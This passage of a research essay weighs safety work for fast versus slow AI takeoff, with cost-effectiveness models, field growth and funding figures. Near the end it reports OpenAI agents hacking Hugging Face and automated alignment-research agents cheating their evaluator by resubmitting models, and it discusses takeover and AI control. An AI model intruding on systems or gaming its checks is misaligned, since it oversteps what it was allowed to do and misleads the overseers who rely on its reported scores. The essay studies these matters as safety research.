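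If Yudkowsky is right, preparing to use human-level AI well achieves little, and people should try to stop anyone from building superintelligence. If Shlegeris is right, a lot depends on how carefully companies use those years, and he expects them to be far more reckless than his argument requires. He thinks people can change companies' behavior enough to reduce the risk substantially without relying much on governments. That would make changing companies' behavior promising work for a slow takeoff.

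### Dangers other than misalignment

JP Addison, who asked the forum question that Byrnes answered, had long expected a fast takeoff in which one AI project would dominate the world. His priorities for that world were to get the leading AI companies concerned about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible. By 2021 he was at least half persuaded that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, with power spread among many actors. He worried much more about a race to the bottom, in which competitors neglect safety to keep up with one another. In their Global Priorities Project essay, Cotton-Barratt and Ord also thought a slow takeoff was more likely to be multipolar, because developers would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to produce alternatives.

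Addison supposed that safe AI might cost 10 percent more to build. Addison thought a few small companies might accept this, but it would take a lot of public pressure to make a trillion-dollar company give up a tenth of its budget. A commenter replied, much as Baumann had argued, that accidents during a slow takeoff could push companies to pay for safety.

Byrnes thought that alignment research was a top priority in either case, because it can reduce the extra time, computing power and testing needed to make AI safe. In a fast takeoff, this helps a careful project win the race. In a slow one, it helps persuade everybody to be careful. Companies may agree to 1 percent more training time, but probably not to a hundred times as much computing power and three more years of tests. On this view, a slow takeoff adds political work without making technical work less important.

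Work on these other dangers is also more likely to matter if AI takeover is less likely. Forethought estimates the value of this work by multiplying how much it would improve a future without takeover by the chance of avoiding takeover. An improvement of 10 units therefore counts as 5 if that chance is 50 percent and 9 if it is 90 percent. MacAskill and Taylor expect the chance to be higher in a slower takeoff, partly because developers can use weaker AI that they trust to monitor and constrain stronger AI. They tentatively recommend that people doing this work focus on long timelines, but are unsure whether people could make larger or smaller improvements if timelines are long.

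The risk of concentrated power is a less convincing reason to prefer work on slow takeoff. Forethought considers it more likely that fewer than 20 people will end up controlling nearly all the world's resources if AI research is fully automated by 2027 than if this happens by 2035, partly because a slower takeoff gives some protection against coups. However, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, uses historical analogies to argue that one actor could still gain a decisive lead in a slow takeoff.

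Vinding doubts that people would have more influence if one AI system were going to dominate. They might have to identify that system in advance and could easily choose the wrong one, whereas institutions and social values affect many actors at once. He also questions whether more is at stake when change is rapid, since gradual change could also commit society permanently to bad values. He claims only that there are good reasons to question a strong focus on fast scenarios, not that slow ones are the better focus.

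Garfinkel's doubts about tractability apply to the most ambitious parts of this work, such as building much stronger international institutions. A more modest rule could solve Addison's problem by making every company pay the same 10 percent for safety, so that none could gain an advantage by refusing.

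## Numerical comparisons and how to split effort

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a table that scores both fast and slow takeoff on scale, tractability and neglectedness. The nearest formal comparison is *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which tests rules for pacing AI development in an 18-month takeoff and a 36-month one. Its inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, the 18-month takeoff has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if companies go at full speed, and about a 40 percent chance if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. All but one of the paper's main comparisons point the same way in the 36-month takeoff. These results help governments decide how fast to let companies develop AI, but not how to divide researchers or money between preparing for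 fast and slow takeoffs.

To compare work on fast and slow takeoff numerically, people have to use estimates from the debate about AI timelines. The most explicit ones come from Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report, *Allocating risk mitigation across time*.

### Early AI against late AI

For Cotton-Barratt, early AI arrives by about 2035 and late AI in the fifty years after that. His direct-value model assumes that work done today has no influence on how much other people do later:

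value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = probability ratio × usefulness ratio × total-work ratio

- The probability ratio is the chance of early AI divided by the chance of late AI.
- The usefulness ratio is how relevant an extra unit of present work would be to early AI, divided by how relevant it would be to late AI. Nearsightedness tends to push it above 1.
- The total-work ratio is all the work that late AI will receive, divided by all the work that early AI will receive. Late AI is on top here because more total work makes an extra unit less valuable.

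Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for usefulness and 10 for total work. Their product is 3.3, so extra work on early AI would do about three times as much good as extra work on late AI, even though the median researcher thought late AI four and a half times as likely.

He left out a ratio for how uncertain people are about each problem's difficulty. Each tenfold increase in work adds about a sixth to the chance of success if the work needed could lie anywhere across six orders of magnitude, and about a third if it could lie anywhere across three. Even this large difference in uncertainty changes the answer only by a factor of two.

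His growth model assumes the opposite, that past work drives all later growth. Suppose a problem has received 50 units of work so far and the total doubles every five years. One extra unit raises the total by 2 percent, and it will still be 2 percent higher in 2030 or 2060. If returns are logarithmic, that 2 percent adds the same amount to the chance of success at either date. The amount of future work therefore doesn't matter, and the comparison depends only on the probabilities and the work done so far. The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on late AI is then about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI.

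Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models. He thought the growth model's assumptions favoured late AI and were probably unrealistic, since growth in a field eventually levels off.

The individual estimates varied widely. Eight people estimated the probability ratio after discussing it, while five estimated each of the other ratios without discussion. The table shows how each result changes when one input is set to its lowest or highest estimate and the others stay at their medians.

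| Input | Range of estimates | Direct-value result | Growth result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 25.5 | 0.51 to 5.1 |
| Usefulness, early ÷ late | 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | – |
| Total work, late ÷ early | 1.4 to 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 | – |
| Past work, late ÷ early | 1 to 10 | – | 0.22 to 2.2 |

In the direct-value model, only the total-work ratio can reverse the result by itself. Early AI is the better target if late AI will receive more than about three times as much work, and four of the five people thought it would. Multiplying all the lowest estimates gives about 0.1, and all the highest about 150. Probably nobody held either extreme set of views, but Cotton-Barratt says that switching from one person's estimates to another's might change a definite preference for early AI into one for late AI. Multiplying medians is also flawed, because the inputs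 are not independent.

He concluded that work on early AI and work on late AI are of broadly similar value, meaning that neither is better by several orders of magnitude. An unusually good opportunity in one will therefore often beat a typical opportunity in the other. He also thought that work on late AI is useful mainly because it attracts more people, so those who do it should choose projects with that in mind. He only weakly recommended a shift towards early AI, and suggested that people put more effort into estimating the inputs.

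As a check on the models, he asked which way people would err without them. People like problems that are close and concrete, which favours work on early AI. But they also hate to look silly, and someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1 percent chance will almost certainly seem to have wasted their time. He thought this fear was probably the stronger influence, so early AI would get too little work. This kind of psychological argument does not reliably predict what people work on. The same fear should discourage them from preparing for an improbable fast takeoff, yet Cotton-Barratt and Ord had found in their Global Priorities Project essay a year earlier that the safety community was already focused on fast takeoff.

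It is also hard to say which work belongs to which scenario. In an online discussion of the 2015 report, *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a reader asked what work on early AI looks like and whether MIRI's research counted. Cotton-Barratt had avoided taking a position because the algebra works whatever the answer. He suggested studying the designs most likely to lead to AI, working on ways to contain it, and collecting good data on human values in case AI can easily learn them, but said all of these might turn out to be useless. The estimates of past and total work depend on this classification, and the five people who supplied them may each have classified the work differently.

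The probability estimates are now out of date. A ratio of 0.22 means that early AI had about an 18 percent chance, assuming that human-level AI would arrive within seventy years. Ord and Greenblatt have recently forecast a much higher chance. If early and late AI are equally likely and the other medians stay the same, the direct-value model gives 15 and the growth model gives 3, so both results favour early AI. But the other medians have probably changed too. If safety researchers have been betting on early AI, as Ord suspects, late AI may no longer have the larger share of past work.

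### More recent estimates for timelines

A commenter on a forum post about AI safety careers estimated how much less valuable safety work is when it targets a later arrival of AI. If the safety community kept growing at its current pace, almost 1,000 times as much work might be done if AI arrives in twenty years as if it arrives in five. The commenter settled on a less extreme figure, guessing that each decade of delay makes work 20 times less valuable because it is less neglected, but twice as valuable because it is more tractable, so its value falls by a factor of 10 per decade overall. Someone replied that their own best guess would have been a factor of 3 to 5, though 10 did not seem crazy.

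Both guesses are steeper than the 2015 estimates. The midpoints of Cotton-Barratt's early and late periods are 10 and 45 years after 2015. Over the 35 years between them, the median ratios for usefulness and total work multiply to 15, or about 2.2 per decade. Forethought's range for the growth of the effective altruism community, 10 to 25 percent a year, would make the community 2.6 to 9.3 times as large in a decade. If those figures are halved for tractability, as the commenter did, value falls by a factor of 1.3 to 4.7. A fall by a factor of 10 therefore requires either faster growth or a lot of work from people outside the community.

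The commenter acknowledged that the penalty might be smaller for work that has a long time to pay off. For instance, very effective field-building could do enough good over twenty years to make up for it.

Levin (2026), in a post on the blog Multiplier, weighted the share of important AI decisions that will be made in each period by how much people can influence them. He took the shares from a conversation with Greenblatt. He adapted the influence estimates from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and warned that the numbers were quite possibly "totally wrong".

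| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Levin applied the weights to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 percent more effective each year until the end of 2036. Without the leverage weights, they give up a period worth 15 to gain 40 percent of the 45 in the next two periods, which is 18, so the degree is worthwhile. With the weights, they give up 44 to gain about 17, so it is not. This reversal depends on the guess that leverage is three times as high before 2029.

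All of these numbers are about when AI arrives. A ten-year delay before human-level AI and a ten-year takeoff after it would both give people ten more years, but they would have human-level AI to study and use only during the takeoff. A factor of 10 per decade of delay is therefore only a rough starting point for estimating how much a ten-year takeoff would reduce the value of work done beforehand.

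### The same formula for takeoff speed

To use the direct-value model for takeoff, let p be the probability of a fast takeoff and 1 − p the probability of a slow one. Then:

value of fast-takeoff work ÷ value of slow-takeoff work = p ÷ (1 − p) × usefulness ratio × total-work ratio

The total-work ratio is now all the work a slow takeoff will receive divided by all the work a fast one will receive.

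The usefulness ratio has to change because it favoured early AI for being nearer, and a fast takeoff starting in 2035 is no nearer than a slow one starting then. The remaining consideration is Cotton-Barratt and Ord's point that later work in a slow takeoff may be several times more valuable. This can enter the formula as less useful present work or as a larger quantity of later work, but not both. If later work gets the extra weight, the usefulness ratio is about 1.

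If tractability and the value of success are equal, extra work on a fast takeoff is more valuable than extra work on a slow one when its probability p is above 1 ÷ (1 + total-work ratio). This break-even probability is about 1 percent if a slow takeoff draws 100 times as much work, and about 9 percent if it draws ten times as much. The actual ratio is disputed. The following table also shows the break-even if marginal value is inversely proportional to the square root of total work.

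| Work in slow ÷ work in fast takeoff | Break-even, logarithmic returns | Break-even, square root |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 37% |
| 10 | 9% | 24% |
| 100 | 1% | 9% |

A difference in the value of success would usually change these numbers less. In Forethought's timelines calculation, success is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027. If success were worth 50 percent more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one, the break-even at ten times the work would rise from 9 to 13 percent.

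The growth model gives a very different answer. If past work is equally relevant to both takeoffs, the past-work ratio is 1 and the comparison depends only on probability. Fast takeoff is then the better target only if it is more likely than not. If past work has been more relevant to fast takeoff, the probability of fast takeoff has to be even higher.

The growth model probably overstates how much early work increases later work, because most of the extra work in a slow takeoff may come from people who would have joined anyway. But even a small influence on those people can raise the break-even substantially. Suppose early researchers do 1 unit of work and latecomers in a slow takeoff add 99, while a fast takeoff receives only the early unit. If a 1 percent increase in early work has no effect on the latecomers, the break-even is 1 percent. If it makes them do 0.1 percent more work, the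 total increase in a slow takeoff is 10.9 times the early increase, and the break-even is about 10 percent. If it makes them do 1 percent more, as in the growth model, the break-even is 50 percent.

Someone who thinks a fast takeoff has a 5 percent chance should therefore prepare for it if early researchers have no influence on later ones, but should prepare for a slow takeoff if early researchers have even this modest amount of influence. This is one way to quantify the first-mover advantage that Cotton-Barratt and Ord's critic had in mind.

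Progress may also grow more slowly than the amount of work. In the scenario used in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, moving all computing power into safety research would multiply safety's share by 20 but make safety learning only about 2.7 times as fast. If returns diminished as quickly in a slow takeoff, 20 times as much work would produce only 2.7 times as much progress, and the break-even would be 27 percent rather than 5 percent. Returns would diminish less for work spread over ten years, because people would have time to build on one another's results.

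### Checking the shape of returns

The break-even probabilities depend heavily on how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used an S-shaped success curve instead of logarithmic returns. In their model, a single funder decides how much to spend each year on safety research and on influence over AI developers. The funder wants to maximise the probability that advanced AI goes well, discounted for other catastrophes and other reasons the work might not matter.

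With Cook's guesses for the inputs, including a budget of $4 billion, this discounted probability is 0.317. It is 0.044 with a hundredth of that budget, 0.092 with a tenth and 0.668 with ten times as much. These results imply that extra money adds probability at an average rate of 0.53 per $4 billion between a hundredth and a tenth of the budget, 0.25 between a tenth and the full budget, and 0.039 between the full budget and ten times as much.

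Extra money therefore does more good when there is less existing funding, but the effect is smaller than under logarithmic returns. One tenfold increase in funding cuts the gain per dollar by a factor of 2.1 and the next by 6.4, whereas logarithmic returns would cut it by 10 each time. If takeoffs followed the same pattern and a slow takeoff received ten times as much work as a fast one, the break-even probability would be between about 14 and 32 percent, rather than the 9 percent implied by logarithmic returns.

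Their model also gives reason to doubt that late work always makes early work less valuable. It allows for a "fire alarm", a period before advanced AI arrives when the funder knows it is coming and can spend quickly. Cook and Corlouer suggest modelling a slow takeoff with very capable AI tools as a fire alarm during which research has high returns. A six-month alarm in which the funder can spend 10 percent of its money raises the discounted probability of success by 36 percent. A year-long alarm in which the funder can spend 20 percent raises it by 56 percent.

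Surprisingly, being able to spend late also made it best to spend more early, possibly because late spending can bring the total to the steep part of the success curve, where earlier work also adds more to the chance of success. If the same happens in a slow takeoff, dividing by total work would undervalue early preparation for it.

However, the model leaves out most research that would happen without the funder's money, and Cook and Corlouer expect this to be its biggest weakness. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument, that research is the main difference between a fast and a slow takeoff, so the model is better evidence about the shape of returns than about which takeoff to prepare for.

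### Dividing a fixed amount of work

The break-even tells one extra person which takeoff to work on. A funder or a whole field also needs to know when to stop. Let F be the total work that a fast takeoff will receive and S the total that a slow one will receive. With logarithmic returns, equal tractability and equal stakes, the aim is to maximise:

p × log F + (1 − p) × log S

An extra unit adds p ÷ F if it goes to fast takeoff and (1 − p) ÷ S if it goes to slow takeoff, leaving out a constant that is the same in both. As long as one of these is larger, moving work towards it improves the total. The best division makes them equal, which happens when:

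F ÷ S = p ÷ (1 − p)

Total work in each scenario should therefore be proportional to that scenario's probability. If a fast takeoff has a 20 percent chance, it should receive a quarter as much work as a slow takeoff.

The 20 percent share for fast takeoff applies to the total work, not to each new budget. Suppose fast takeoff will otherwise receive 1 unit of work and slow takeoff 100, and a funder can add 10. With slow takeoff at 100, the target for fast takeoff is 25, so all 10 units should go to fast takeoff, which brings it to only 11. A funder with 34 units should give the first 24 to fast takeoff and divide the other 10 in proportion to probability, 2 to fast and 8 to slow, which brings the totals to 27 and 108.

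How the 10 new units of work are split makes a big difference. If each doubling of work on a scenario adds 5 percentage points to the chance of success in that scenario, giving all 10 units to fast takeoff raises the overall chance of success by about 3.5 points. Giving 2 to fast takeoff and 8 to slow takeoff raises it by 2 points, and giving all 10 to slow takeoff raises it by 0.55.

Most of the 100 units for slow takeoff might come from governments and companies after takeoff begins, so today's researchers could spend almost all their time on fast takeoff and the final totals could still heavily favour slow takeoff. If those governments and companies don't contribute, slow takeoff might receive only 2 units. The target for fast takeoff would then be half a unit, which it already exceeds, so the first new units should go to slow takeoff.

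The same caution applies to Levin's weighted shares. They show where the most valuable opportunities are now, not how much of the field's work each period should finally receive, although he suggests they imply such an allocation. Suppose leverage before 2029 is three times as high only because that period will receive a third as much work as each of the next two periods, and leverage after 2036 is a third as high because that period will receive three times as much. The period before 2029 then gets about 6 percent of all work. Under the rule above, it should get 15 percent, equal to its share of important decisions. New work should go there first, but should start going elsewhere long before the period's share reaches 44 percent.

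Transfer also changes the target. Let a be the share of fast-takeoff work that is also useful in a slow takeoff, and b the share of slow-takeoff work that is also useful in a fast one. If F and S include this transferred work, the best division becomes:

F ÷ S = [p × (1 − b)] ÷ [(1 − p) × (1 − a)]

If 60 percent of fast-takeoff work is also useful in a slow takeoff, but only 20 percent of slow-takeoff work is useful in a fast one, a fast takeoff with a 20 percent chance should have half as much useful work as a slow one, rather than a quarter. If both kinds of work transfer equally well, the target stays at a quarter.

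### A portfolio of specialists

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suggested that people might do better with separate projects for early and late AI than with a single strategy for both. The rule for dividing work supports this for the field as a whole, but it does not require each person to work on every scenario. In the example above, an extra unit of work on fast takeoff is at first 25 times as valuable as one on slow takeoff, but only 2.3 times as valuable after the funder has added 10 units. From then on, anyone who is more than 2.3 times as productive at slow-takeoff work as at fast-takeoff work should work on slow takeoff.

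Delaney (*What timelines to act on*, 2026) thinks people at leading AI developers and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students more on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. Work on a developer's internal policies can have an effect very soon, while a student needs years to gain the skills and seniority to have much influence. US policy work can matter on almost any timeline, but policy in China or in middle powers matters more if AI takes longer to arrive.

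Delaney leans slightly towards short timelines and suggests focusing on the date by which one thinks AI has a 30 percent chance of arriving. One of his reasons is that people can change direction more easily if AI turns out to be late than if it turns out to be early. The same applies to takeoff, though some preparations for a slow takeoff still need to start early. Delaney gives community building as an example of work that people cannot rush at the end.

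Another of his reasons is that much of the danger may lie on unusually short timelines, but this applies only if the overall risk is low. If the risk is very high, extra work may achieve more on longer timelines. So two people who agree about when AI will arrive can reasonably work on different scenarios if they disagree about how hard it is to survive.

Ord defends specialisation on similar grounds in his interview with Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He argues that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible timeline, but individuals need not hedge against all of them. He thinks a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value because AI could arrive first. A project that would otherwise have ten times the impact of the alternative is still five times as good after losing half its value.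 The same reasoning applies to takeoff speed. If a project works only in a slow takeoff, a 20 percent chance that takeoff will be too fast reduces its expected value by a fifth, which a person's skills or connections could easily outweigh.

A reader of Delaney's essay asked for a table with kinds of work as rows, timelines as columns and a rough rating of leverage in each cell. Work that scored well in every column would be a good choice for someone very uncertain about timelines. A table with fast and slow takeoff as columns would do the same for takeoff speed, but dividing the field's effort also requires knowing how much work each column will receive. Delaney thinks it could be interesting to study how the safety community now divides its effort between timelines. A similar count for takeoff speed would help show whether work on fast takeoff is still below its target, though it could not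 measure the work people will do once takeoff begins.

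## How much work each scenario will receive from others

Cotton-Barratt and Ord guessed that a slow takeoff would attract perhaps hundreds of times as much work as a fast one. Today's safety researchers are at work whichever takeoff comes, so total work in the two scenarios differs only in what people add once takeoff begins. Counting today's researchers therefore cannot show whether the guess is right.

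Suppose takeoff begins in 2030, after 10,000 person-years of safety work, with 3,000 people working on the problem and nobody joining them. They add 750 person-years if takeoff lasts three months and 30,000 if it lasts ten years. Including the earlier work, the slow takeoff receives 3.7 times as much work as the fast one. Newcomers reacting to the danger would raise this ratio. Extra work before 2030 would lower it, because that work counts towards both totals.

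The available figures for people and money in AI safety do not separate work on fast takeoff from work on slow takeoff, but they are still useful for estimating how quickly the total can grow.

### The size of the field

According to a count from September 2025, AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time people, about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. An estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff. The total grew by about 40 percent a year between the two estimates, but a curve fitted to the number of technical staff since 2010 gives annual growth of 21 percent.

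The count covers organisations found through Google and an AI research tool, with staff numbers estimated from their websites. It misses several Chinese groups and people who do safety research at universities or companies that don't call it that. It can also overcount staff at institutes with broader interests. The 21 percent may be too low, because the curve seems to rely on one headcount per organisation and the year it was founded. That would give each organisation its present size from the start and make the early field look larger than it was.

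The number of research papers has grown faster. Another analysis used a language model to classify the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts, and it classed 2,328 as AI safety. The yearly count rose from 9 in 2019 to 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025, and two of the three conferences had already accepted 999 in 2026. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the growth now comes from people whom a headcount of safety organisations misses, though some of their papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk.

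The best figures for 2026 are for funding. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, and its figures as of 1 November add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Several of these figures are guesses or targets, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The list also leaves out AI companies' and governments' own spending.

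Tripling funding will not triple the amount of work done in the same year. Many of the largest grants cover several years, such as more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to spend more on computing power and to raise salaries, so each researcher costs more. Some organisations are nevertheless growing quickly. Kairos, which helps bring people into AI safety, has doubled in size in six months and plans to double again in the next six.

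### What growth does to the comparison

Small differences in the growth rate become large over a long takeoff. In 15 years, growth of 10 percent a year multiplies annual effort by about 4, growth of 25 percent by about 28, and growth of 58 percent by almost 1,000. The first two rates bound Forethought's range for the effective altruism community, and the third matches the forum commenter's guess in the previous section. All three come from the debate about timelines, but the same arithmetic applies to a 15-year takeoff.

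If effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the total work done so far grows at that rate too. In that case, the multiples also give the ratio of total work in a slow takeoff to total work in a very short takeoff that starts on the same date. The table shows the break-even probabilities they imply under the direct-value model with logarithmic returns, as in the previous section.

| Growth per year | Work ratio, 5-year takeoff | Break-even | Work ratio, 15-year takeoff | Break-even |
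|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 38% | 4.2 | 19% |
| 25% | 3.1 | 25% | 28 | 3.4% |
| 40% | 5.4 | 16% | 156 | 0.6% |
| 58% | 9.8 | 9% | 955 | 0.1% |

Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 10 percent chance and expects growth of 25 percent a year should prepare for the fast one if the alternative is a fifteen-year takeoff, but not if the alternative lasts five years. Two people can therefore disagree about neglectedness only because they have slow takeoffs of different lengths in mind.

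The highest rate is hard to sustain. Starting from 1,100 people, 15 years of growth gives about 4,600 at 10 percent a year, 31,000 at 25 percent, and a million at 58 percent. Reaching a million would require governments and large companies to do most of the hiring, or AI to do much of the work.

### How a neglectedness score goes out of date

A neglectedness score based on the current headcount falls as the field grows, halving every 3.6 years at 21 percent annual growth and about every two years at 40 percent. Funding can change even faster. Coefficient Giving's annual commitments will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a score based on its 2024 giving would now make the field look about six times as neglected as it is.

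A score based on total work goes out of date more slowly than one based on headcount. Suppose that by the end of 2025 the field had done five years' worth of work at its 2025 pace, and that it did three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The total would rise from 5 to 8, so the value of an extra unit of work would fall by three-eighths, whereas the headcount score would fall by two-thirds. If the score already includes a forecast of future work, only growth that differs from the forecast changes the score. For instance, a model from 2022 predicted 484 technical staff in 2025, but the count was 620.

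A neglectedness score should come with the date of the count, what the count covers, the assumed growth rate and the time by which the work has to be finished, so that readers can update it later. "About 1,100 people at safety organisations in September 2025, growing by 21 to 40 percent a year, for a takeoff that starts in 2030 and lasts ten years" gives them figures to update, which "highly neglected" does not.

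The field could also become more neglected again, because much of its money depends on what AI companies are worth. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that a further $40 billion a year depended on two stock-market listings. The first, Anthropic's, took place on 19 November. The listing valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and the co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

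Austin Chen, Manifund's founder, asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely these companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had estimated 10 percent, and said their own guess would be higher if anything. With logarithmic returns, a 10 percent chance that total work will be only a fifth as large raises the expected value of an extra unit of work by 40 percent. Another respondent suggested that money might matter much less after a crash. A crash would probably accompany slower progress towards human-level AI, so it is more relevant to timelines than to takeoff speed.

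### What happened after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over multiple days. The incident is an early test of whether visible danger leads to more safety work.

Funders did give far more, but mostly for reasons other than the incident. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. It attributes its growth to shorter timelines and to wanting organisations to be ready for the new donors it expects. Its giving had already doubled the year before, and it had been working on faster grant decisions since the spring. A prize from the Survival and Flourishing Fund is more closely related to the incident. It offers $5 million to $20 million for getting AI companies to inspect one another for security risks, such as AI getting out of a test environment.

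According to Manifund, Mercor promised $5 million in September for research on topics that include escapes from test environments, and in October Nvidia promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. OpenAI has introduced what the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". How much these measures add depends on what would have happened without them. Total safety work goes up if a company moves engineers from products to safety, but pausing a training run adds to it only if researchers spend the extra time on safety.

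The US government has done less. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that its new Super Intelligence Force met for the first time in October. The force commissioned a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of AI models, and ordered an incident reporting system. Such a system could attract more work later by making failures easier to see.

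Attention grew much faster than work. The blogger Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thinks concern accelerated after the intrusion but reached a tipping point only when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned. He quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had increased as much in a week as in the previous year. It still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Nate Soares of MIRI had arranged to meet one member of Congress and ended up answering questions from about six.

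By October, safety-minded donors were spending heavily on elections, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races*. In November, voters in ten states decided questions about data centres. In *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, the Center for AI Safety counts 44 of the 45 results as favouring new restrictions or opposing new developments. But it warns that such restrictions may do little to reduce catastrophic risk, since companies can build elsewhere and improve their algorithms without new data centres.

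Votes, meetings and election spending do not belong in the total for safety work. They may lead to safety work if new laws make companies test and repair their systems or if governments pay for research. They may also delay human-level AI or make a fast takeoff less likely, but those effects belong under timelines and probability.

The evidence from 2026 supports only a modest version of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's prediction. Philanthropic funding roughly tripled, and even if it tripled every year, it would take almost five years to grow two hundredfold. A slow takeoff could last that long, but a takeoff of a year or two would end before then.

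The work that these warnings attract also counts towards both scenarios if human-level AI is still to come. If, as before, early researchers do 1 unit of work and latecomers in a slow takeoff add 200, the slow takeoff receives 201 times as much work as the fast one. If warnings before takeoff raise the early work to 10 units and the latecomers still add 200, the ratio falls to 21 and the break-even probability rises from 0.5 to 4.5 percent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument is therefore strongest if danger becomes visible only after takeoff begins.

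### Whether to count work by AI

All these figures are for human work, or money that mostly pays for it. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some alignment research themselves. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to train ten failures out of other AI models, one failure at a time:

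- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- jailbreaks, or obeying a harmful request in disguise
- prompt injection, or following instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception, or stating what the model privately knows to be false
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violation
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal rather than doing what the user wants
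- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could read and build on one another's results. A monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

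The score on each test was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests, which penalises uneven progress. Closing 80 percent of the gap on two tests and 10 percent on a third gives a geometric mean of 40 percent, whereas an ordinary average would be 57 percent.

The best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. They also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human proposal, and did so on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas. Starting an agent from a human idea did not improve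 its results.

The comparison overstates the agents' advantage because people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people only 20 percent, but the figure for people is an average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

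Another test more closely resembled a takeoff, in which AI would have to align its successors. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best solution closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to open-ended research whose answers are hard to check. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same model hoping for a luckier score, and warn that more determined cheating could be harder to catch. Another study, published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than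 single agents.

AI work should therefore count towards the total for problems where people can measure success, but not yet for the rest. AI could do a very large amount of work on the measurable problems, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips it trained models on, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. If half of alignment is measurable and AI does ten times as much work on that half as people do, a single total for both halves would hide that the other half is as neglected as before.

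Counting AI work also weakens the assumption that a fast takeoff leaves no time for more research. Thousands of agents could do a great deal in a month, but they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. In 30 days, researchers could run 1,440 half-hour experiments one after another, but only ten three-day experiments. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to appear only when AI works on a task for days, so alignment research may speed up less than capabilities research. A slow takeoff would leave time for these longer experiments and for people to check the results.

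### What stays neglected in a crowded field

Growth has been very uneven. Interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), alignment training, adversarial robustness and red-teaming account for nearly three-quarters of the safety papers at the three conferences. Only 34 of the 2,328 papers are mainly about scheming and deception, and 9 are about control (keeping AI from doing harm even if it is trying to). Counting only conference papers exaggerates the gap, since safety researchers publish much of their work elsewhere. Redwood's large grant also shows funders have not overlooked control.

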